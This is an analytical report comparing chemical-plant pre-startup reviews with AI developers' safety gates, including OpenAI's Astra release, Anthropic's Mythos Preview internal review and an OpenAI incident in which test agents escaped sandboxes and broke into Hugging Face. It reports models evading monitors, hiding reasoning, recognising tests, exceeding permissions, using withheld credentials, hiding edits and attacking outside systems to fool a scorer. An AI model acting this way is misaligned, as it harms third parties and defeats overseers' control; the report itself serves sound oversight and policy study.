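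The low number of deficient reviews is weak evidence that reviews work well. The Board chose these cases because something in the safety programme had failed, and some of the accidents may not have followed a startup that needed a review. The overlap with other failings is more informative, although it rests on only three cases. All three with a deficient review also had failings in the hazard analysis and in management of change, on which the review relies.

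After Texas City, OSHA found 301 wilful violations and BP paid a $21 million fine, the largest in the agency's 35-year history. After Institute, OSHA identified 12 breaches of the process safety rule, two of which it classed as repeat violations. These totals cover many different requirements, so they are of little use for estimating how often OSHA cites employers over the pre-startup review.

Earlier checks had missed or failed to correct the problems at both sites. In 2004, BP auditors examined areas including the isomerisation unit's pre-startup reviews and reported no findings specific to the unit. Their audits concentrated on management systems and did little to verify how people worked in practice. OSHA cited Bayer in 2005 for deficient hazard analyses at Institute, and Bayer certified that it had corrected them. OSHA did not return to verify the corrections, and investigators later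 found some of them inadequate.

### What the Board recommended

Many of the Board's recommendations after Texas City concerned causes that a pre-startup review might not have fixed. It asked the American Petroleum Institute, which writes industry technical standards, for new guidance on keeping occupied trailers away from hazardous equipment and for safer alternatives to drums with open stacks. It also called for an independent panel to examine safety at BP, and that panel found significant process safety problems at all five of the company's US refineries. The Board asked OSHA to carry out more comprehensive inspections under the process safety rule and to hire or train enough specialists to do them.

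After the Institute accident, the Chemical Safety Board told Bayer to test the assumptions in its hazard analyses, especially about what would happen if someone deliberately bypassed a safeguard. It also told Bayer to make sure its procedures covered every phase of operation, including startup after a turnaround. According to Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast*, the Board also wanted OSHA to expand a programme of targeted inspections at chemical plants. Bayer never rebuilt the methomyl unit.

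The Board's announcement, *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011), also recommended that West Virginia create its own system for overseeing chemical plants, modeled on the one in Contra Costa County, California. Plants there pay fees that fund a team of county engineers, who inspect each plant every three years. Major accidents and releases at the plants fell from 11 in 2001 to none in 2009. These figures cover only nine plants and have no comparison group, so they do not prove that the inspections caused the drop, but regular visits by independent engineers could reveal habits such as bypassing interlocks.

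## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the release of Astra

BP had a written restart policy at Texas City, but nobody followed it. OpenAI's written policy for dangerous models is the Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023 and replaced with a second version in April 2025. In August and September 2026, the company had to apply it to Astra, a new model that reached the framework's highest level of danger.

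### What the framework covers

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). It tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

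The first version also tracked persuasion, which OpenAI dropped in 2025 because it did not meet these criteria. OpenAI now addresses it through other rules, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that persuasion calls for a society-wide response, but argued that OpenAI still needs its own.

In each tracked area, a model is High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit useful software flaws. A Critical model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack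 on such targets when given only a broad goal.

A High model needs safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. For Critical models, the framework's table of thresholds also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version gives examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

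*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, called the second version clearly better than the first, partly because it covers harm from a misaligned model during internal deployment. But the post objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, and that the framework is therefore not much of a commitment. The criticism is fair, because the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the people making the decision also judge what is sufficient.

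### Who decides

Before deployment, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, so that the results reflect what a determined attacker could get out of it. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks experts to investigate further. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, which safeguards address each possibility, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards or find them inadequate.

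The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the go/no-go decision and can do so without the group's participation. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's policy is therefore clearer about who can refuse than the US rule on pre-startup reviews, which gives that right to nobody in particular. Its weakness is that the advisers depend on the leaders they advise for their places on the group.

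The framework also has a rough equivalent of management of change. OpenAI must reassess an existing model if it changes the conditions of use so much that the earlier reports no longer apply. Examples include letting customers train the model further and publishing its parameters so that anyone can run it.

### If a rival releases a model without safeguards

One clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that such a release could raise the risk to the world whatever it does, which limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards more protective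 than the other developer's, to avoid a race to the bottom.

These conditions are less reassuring than they appear, because OpenAI decides whether it has met them and the minimum standard depends on the least careful developer. A chemical plant may not skip its review because a competitor skipped one. The argument for adjusting to competitors has some force where the danger is misuse, since a criminal whom one model refuses can turn to another. It has very little where the danger is that a model acts without authorisation, because a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's model safer to run. OpenAI did not rely on this clause when it explained its decision on Astra in *Path to Astra*.

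### How OpenAI classified Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It had classified earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

The announcement came soon after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI tightened security around Astra, began monitoring all its use of software tools, and paused any work with it that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning runs for two weeks.

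It is debatable whether this met the framework's instruction to halt development. OpenAI continued work that satisfied the new controls, and it could argue that those controls were the Critical standard the framework called for. It also only suspected at that point that the model was Critical. But outsiders had no published standard to compare the controls with.

Further tests removed most of the doubt. OpenAI first ran Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent. A perfect score shows only that a model is at least as capable as the test can measure, much as the transmitter at Texas City could not register liquid above nine feet. OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, the possibility that the answers might have been in Astra's training data.

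It therefore built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than Sol while generating far less text. It also discovered two unreported flaws during the test and used them in an attack.

Finally, experts tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. These results are better evidence than the benchmark score, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

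### The safeguards and the release

OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably. In tests with prompts written to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Because some requests still got through, OpenAI also used separate software to detect misuse and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky.

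OpenAI relied mainly on training to prevent unauthorised actions, with monitoring as a second layer. Its monitors examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, and can stop a task automatically. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's internal monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it covered. OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra.

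OpenAI disclosed a weakness in the monitors on the day it released Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to contain evidence of misbehaviour. Astra also has more control over what it writes there. When researchers told the models how to write their reasoning, for example in alternating capital and small letters, Astra complied 61 per cent of the time and Sol 16 per cent, in chains of thought of similar length. When researchers told Astra to sabotage a task secretly, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI was still confident enough to release Astra because, in most tests, it was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions.

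*Path to Astra* announced that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI released the model two days later, on 3 September. The announcement explains the company's reasons in some detail but does not name the person who made the decision or report what the Safety Advisory Group recommended.

According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, at release users could ask Astra for defensive work such as checking code for security problems, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities, and planned to extend access to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

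### The promised rewrite

On 18 August, between the first warning about Astra and its release, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during both training and deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the plan that day.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework. On 28 September, it was still working on a framework to codify its practices for training runs. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists nine posts between 7 October and 9 November, and none is a new Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, is a separate document about legal compliance. When releasing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

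OpenAI therefore seems to have released its first Critical model under a policy it had expected to update first. It imposed new requirements on Astra that delayed both development and release. But within about four weeks, while the model was on hold, OpenAI both wrote those requirements and judged whether it had met them.

### Checking a design and discovering a hazard

Reviewers at a chemical plant can check a pipe against its specification because an engineer decided beforehand what it should be made of and how much pressure it should withstand. A frontier model has no equivalent specification for its abilities, which emerge from training, so the developer has to find out afterwards what they are. An evaluation gate must therefore serve largely as a process hazard analysis as well as a pre-startup review. A plant's hazard analysis can also miss something, but it usually deals with chemicals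 whose properties chemists have already measured.

This makes it hard to know when an evaluation is finished. A reviewer can stop after checking every valve on the drawing, but a tester who finds no dangerous ability may not have tried the right prompt or tool. The result also depends on which version of the model the tester uses. OpenAI's published results for Astra on the V8 flaws reflect the access it planned to give approved defenders, not the version for ordinary users.

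Testing a model for a dangerous ability can itself create a danger, whereas inspecting a chlorine valve does not normally release any chlorine. In a test on V8, Astra produced working attacks that used two unreported flaws, and OpenAI then had to tell V8's maintainers about them.

Checking the safeguards is closer to a plant review. Staff can confirm that a monitor is running and can stop a task, just as an operator can test an alarm. It is harder to show that the monitor will detect a kind of misbehaviour nobody has seen before.

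### How well tests predict behaviour in use

A developer needs to know what a model can do and how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most tests are poor at predicting the rate of misbehaviour because they cover too few situations, they are unlike normal use, and models can often recognise them as tests.

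The OpenAI researchers tried a method called Deployment Simulation, in which they took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and deleted the last reply from each. The new model then wrote its own reply, and another model checked it for misbehaviour. The researchers used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rate after release, and could later check the forecast against the new model's real conversations. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about using a tool.

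The study's most prominent result is that the simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent). OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was correct in 7 (54 per cent). The 13 cases cover only forbidden content, and only where the rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. When Williams and colleagues included the other kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation's accuracy was 84 per cent.

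The 92 per cent figure is encouraging but is based on few cases, and a developer can't know before a release which rates will change that much. The researchers fixed their forecasts for one model, GPT-5.4, before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after its release. They analysed the other three releases in retrospect.

A tougher comparison was with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better on average, partly because many of the rates had barely changed.

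OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. The worst for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic and presents it as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attributed most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to fix.

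The method has a more basic limit for a decision like the one on Astra. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Successful attacks on critical infrastructure could be far rarer than that, and a single one could be a catastrophe. Past conversations are also a poor guide to what people will attempt with a much more capable model. OpenAI therefore says that the simulation can supplement expert attempts to provoke harmful behaviour but can't replace them.

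### Models that recognise a test

Because Deployment Simulation uses real conversations, it is harder for a model to recognise as a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations, 5.1 per cent of simulated ones and almost all traditional tests as tests.

The results for Astra were less clear. Before its release, OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. In one of the flagged Astra attempts, a user asked the model to publish an urgent change from unreviewed code, and Astra altered a safeguard that would have prevented the change from being published.

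However, the possibility of a test came up in Astra's chain of thought in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. The difference in serious misbehaviour remained after OpenAI excluded tasks where this happened with either model, which is somewhat reassuring. But the monitor also used the chain of thought to judge misbehaviour, and OpenAI had found that Astra's was less revealing than Sol's.

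Apollo Research, which had three days to test a nearly final version, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo therefore did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence that Astra was aligned or misaligned.

In one of two tests of whether Astra would attack systems outside its task, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding software, which they were not supposed to touch. Sol attacked that target in 55 per cent of attempts and Astra in none. The other test gave a very different result. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised its system card to stress that finding no failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

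The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the other test, and OpenAI included the findings in the same system card. This test also used difficult hacking problems, but in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Its actions across these tests included submitting malicious code to simulated open-source projects and inventing identities to deceive their developers.

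Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated, then acted outside their instructions.

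## Reviews before staff use a model: Claude Mythos Preview and Google DeepMind's framework

A developer's staff have usually been using a model for weeks before the developer decides whether to release it. The AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each introduced a check before some of that internal use. Anthropic first did so in February 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it later decided not to offer to the general public.

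### Mythos Preview, February to April 2026

With earlier models, Anthropic let employees use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. They could connect it to coding tools and let it run commands with little supervision. Mythos Preview improved so quickly in training that Anthropic worried it might damage the company's systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company therefore held it back from general staff use for 24 hours of testing.

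During that time only a small group had access. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen kinds of test in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests from staff to coding agents, checked whether the model deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own parameters or the company's most important cryptographic keys. The model refused to help with the thefts. It was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out. The team found no sign of consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation before the company lifted the block, and internal use began on 24 February.

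The review missed the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic later observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. When a researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation job, it shut down every user's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another posted internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes. In several cases, the model searched a computer's memory and found login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Once, it found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the change history.

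Anthropic later found that the tests had missed this behaviour because it was rare and appeared in long sessions, which its automated tester struggled to imitate. The 24-hour limit also encouraged the team to look for blatant failures, and restricting access to a small group reduced the variety of work the model did. A longer review would give testers more time to find rare failures, but a small group would still set the model fewer kinds of task than a whole company does.

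Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, exactly six weeks after internal use began. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, gives the interval as "at least six weeks". Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without help, so Anthropic gave access only to a limited set of partners that maintain important software. The terms restricted them to cybersecurity work, and Anthropic urged them not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

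By then Anthropic had adjusted the model's training several times in response to the incidents. The company had not seen the final version behave as badly, but it did not think the problem was completely gone. Anthropic's staff and some outside pilot users had therefore worked with more reckless versions than the one the partners received in April.

### What Anthropic's policy required

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Version 3.0 replaced version 2.2 on 24 February, the day staff began using Mythos Preview.

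Once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research, the older version required Anthropic to write a case identifying the most immediate misalignment risks, those from a model pursuing its own goals, and explaining how the company had reduced them. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, had not crossed the threshold, but that it was becoming hard to rule out a crossing with confidence. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the original 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

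Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, Anthropic's regular public assessments of the overall danger from its models. These had to cover an internal model only if Anthropic determined it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The last Risk Report before April did not cover models beyond Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had not been aware of the level of risk from the early versions of Mythos Preview when it first gave them to staff. The rule's weakness is that the duty to report on an internal model begins late if the company underestimates the model's risk.

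Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, is more specific. It requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public. The rule covers sabotage by a misaligned model and the automation of research. If it had applied in February, and Anthropic had recognised the risk on the first day of internal use, the analysis would have been due on 26 March, 12 days before the company published one.

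Risk Reports now appear every three to six months. They must cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and must reassess whether decisions to deploy such models between reports still seem reasonable. But the policy's rules on Risk Reports and governance do not require a model to pass a particular test before staff use it. Anthropic has said it will repeat the 24-hour review for future models. This promise is useful, but Anthropic could drop it more easily than a written requirement.

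### Google DeepMind's thresholds for internal use

Google DeepMind's rule depends on what a model can do and what staff want to use it for. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in September that it would extend its safety case reviews, which had covered external launches, to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in AI research. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, instead refers to "high-risk" internal deployments, which it defines as uses by Google employees that could enable severe harm, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research. A small team could therefore need approval if its work were sensitive enough.

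Such use requires a safety case once a model reaches either of two capability thresholds. A model reaches the acceleration threshold when people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation threshold when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

The acceleration threshold is an odd trigger for a review before use, because a model can only reach it after staff have used the model. Google DeepMind partly compensates with alert thresholds, which it sets slightly lower so that it can prepare in advance. It also has a lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this threshold if it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without extra protections, Google DeepMind can't rule out that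 the model could significantly undermine human control. High-risk internal use then requires an approved assessment of the remaining risk, but not a full safety case.

The framework's requirements for misuse are much lighter. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, Google DeepMind requires protections before external deployment but not before internal deployment. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with employees who might abuse the model. Those measures may be reasonable for a malicious employee, but at Anthropic the danger came from a model with strong cybersecurity skills whose users had asked for ordinary work. Under Google DeepMind's framework, such a model would need an internal review only if it also reached the threshold for stealth or for AI research.

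Another limitation is that the framework does not require a full assessment before employees start using a new model. Google DeepMind must carry out its main capability assessment before the model's first external deployment, which could be weeks later. The company does check versions of a model during development, and it can judge the model's research ability from the company's own rate of progress.

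### Comparing the two approaches

Anthropic's practice in February was stricter than its written policy, so the table shows them separately.

| | Anthropic's 24-hour review | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unusually fast progress in training | Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks | A model reaches a threshold for AI research or stealth, and staff want to use it for high-risk work |
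| Evidence | About a dozen quick tests | A published analysis and regular Risk Reports | A risk assessment, with a safety case at the AI research thresholds |
| Decision-maker | Research leaders | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" |
| If the evidence is inadequate | Wider staff use stays blocked | The two officers decide what to do | The high-risk use may not begin, but development may continue |

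As written, Google DeepMind's rule is closer to a pre-startup safety review, because approval must come before the risky use. Anthropic's policy mostly requires the company to explain itself afterwards, but it is more specific about who is responsible. Staff, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, all see the Risk Reports. Google DeepMind's framework mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but does not identify who can refuse approval. A blog post by frontierrisk, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the governance section thin and objected that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

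The two companies also give outsiders different evidence about their reviews. Anthropic published an account of what its review had missed, so outsiders can judge how well it worked. A safety case could be far more thorough than a day of tests, but Google DeepMind's framework does not commit the company to publishing one.

### The case for lighter internal gates

A developer has fewer employees than customers and knows who they are. It can check their backgrounds, record what they do and withdraw a model within minutes if something goes wrong. Very few employees are likely to want a biological weapon. For internal use, the developer can therefore reasonably do without some of the misuse protections it needs for a public release.

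Internal use also helps find problems. In about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview had privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the system card, argues that real work by staff avoids this difficulty, because there is no test for the model to recognise. The incidents after 24 February support the argument. If Anthropic had limited the model to a small test group until April, it might have sent partners a version whose worst behaviour it had not yet seen.

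One of Anthropic's experiments further supports this. Researchers trained a model to put flaws in code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit missed this behavior, but its monitoring of the model in use caught it. In this case, a strict review beforehand would have given false assurance, and monitoring would have been the better protection.

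### The case against

Trusting employees offers little protection when the model itself might misbehave. Anthropic staff used Mythos Preview for research, model training and security, often without watching each step. The company did not let the model manage access controls, but it concluded that limits on the model's permissions were not enough to rule out any of the routes to serious harm it had considered, which included hiding weaknesses in code and corrupting the training data of later models.

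Monitoring reduces this risk but has gaps. Anthropic's main monitoring system used Opus 4.6 to examine records of what Mythos Preview had done, so it could detect an action only afterwards. It covered most but not all agentic use. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat it, and the best human-devised attack escaped detection almost every time. Anthropic thought the model was unlikely to exploit such weaknesses unless someone told it about them. That is plausible for Mythos Preview but a poor basis for giving more capable models the same freedom.

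Safeguards can also be weaker outside the public product. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that ended in April 2026. Contractors are not employees, but the lapse shows that a protection a company considers essential for customers can be missing elsewhere. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists problems that Anthropic disclosed in August, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic described expanding its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

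Reviewing a model late is especially risky when the model is used in AI research. A model that helps train and test its successor could influence both the successor's behavior and the evidence people use to judge it. By the time a release review began, some of the damage might already be built into the successor. Google DeepMind's research thresholds address this danger.

Some models will never go through a release review. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which staff were using heavily for coding and agentic work but which the company had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

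The case for a stricter gate is therefore strongest where a model has wide permissions or does AI research, and weakest where a few people are testing it on an isolated computer. Maheshwari and colleagues propose that whenever a developer gives staff a substantially more capable or riskier model, it should write a risk report arguing that the model is safe to deploy. Laws in California, New York and the European Union already require some reporting on internal use.

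Even a strict review before staff use would come too late for some hazards. In about one in every 10,000 training episodes, Mythos Preview got around network restrictions, reached the internet, and used what it downloaded as a shortcut to finish its task.

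## Evaluations that did harm before any release: the OpenAI incident of July 2026

OpenAI's models also got around network restrictions during training, and in July 2026 the same behavior led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time, so the harm came from the procedure that was supposed to inform the release gate. Such a gate would never have applied to the model most responsible, because OpenAI had no plans to release it.

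### From the first signs to the alarm

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this model Internal Model 1. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI trained it to persist and to work with other agents. Reinforcement learning for this and several other research models began in May and June. In many of the training tasks, agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, each in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), but they could download software from a shared internal service.

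On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note in the shared service asking other agents for it. Others found the note and began leaving their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time.

The next signs came during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. On 26 June, agents taking the test gained administrator control of the shared service. A security tool raised an alarm the next day. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and to the message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, rebuilt the service, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations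 on 7 July.

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Most of the activity came from Internal Model 1, though agents running Sol also took part. Other agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, and by 19 July they had full control of one of the company's research clusters.

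Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm over unusual activity in OpenAI's systems, and staff began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. They connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

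OpenAI also let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the new message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but most of those active on the board at its height joined anyway, though a few refused.

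### The restart on 7 July

OpenAI's repairs dealt with the intrusion its staff had found. Staff removed a shared login from new research work, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and limited the requests agents could make to it. Rebuilding the service wiped the message board as a side effect. On 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. About 35 hours later, agents got through by exploiting a different, previously unknown flaw.

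The repairs closed one way out of the sandbox but did not change Internal Model 1, which had already learned to look for others. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents had the message board and unintended internet access. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model, it found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them and shared information without permission. They had sometimes earned rewards for doing so, which made the behaviour more likely to recur.

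Several people at OpenAI knew part of this before the restart. One team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, and the staff who responded to the alarm on 27 June had also seen the board. Yet OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Similarly, before the Texas City restart, operators reported faults that never reached senior managers.

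In its two accounts of the incident, OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or describe any review beforehand. It has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. This suggests that the authority was unclear in July, but it does not show that nobody considered the risk. Wijk and colleagues could not settle the question because they concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and their remit excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's response.

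### What a readiness review would have asked

A review on 6 July could have started with the safeguards. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers, the software that blocks dangerous cybersecurity work in its public products, to measure the model's full ability. But the evaluation also ran without other protections, including the standard instructions that tell a model to stay within its task and an automated reviewer that checks risky actions. OpenAI later found that using the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

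Reviewers could also have asked whether anyone was monitoring the evaluations. By July, OpenAI had software monitoring the chain of thought in many of its frontier training runs and in most of its employees' use of coding agents, but it did not run this software on the evaluations in the incident. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

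That estimate is plausible but may be generous, because it describes the monitoring OpenAI had in late August, after studying the incident. The July version might have performed worse. An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it. When the security tool raised one on 27 June, the responders found the cause and let the evaluation continue. A review would therefore have needed to settle, before the agents started again, which findings required a stop and who could order one.

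The test itself was another problem. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and its creators had warned that some might be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve a task rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way around it. OpenAI could have set the unsolved tasks aside, or let agents report a task as impossible without penalty.

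Much of the attack did not even help the agents cheat. Many had already worked out the answers they were supposed to find, but believed the scoring software would also check how they had found them. They broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the software did not include it, so the agents' scores did not improve.

A good review would probably not have found the flaw that let the agents out on 8 July. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and neither it nor the developer of the shared service had known about the flaw. But if the reviewers had known what happened in May and June, they would have had strong reasons to assume that agents would try to escape again and cooperate if they could. They could have cut off the shared service or insisted on live monitoring.

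They could also have asked for fewer agents at the start. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments that began on 8 July. Starting with a few dozen would have limited the damage, but it might also have given false reassurance, because the attack depended on hundreds of agents finding one another.

### Other tests that reached real systems

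The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began a cybersecurity test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI made its incident public. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers. The agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran the test 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

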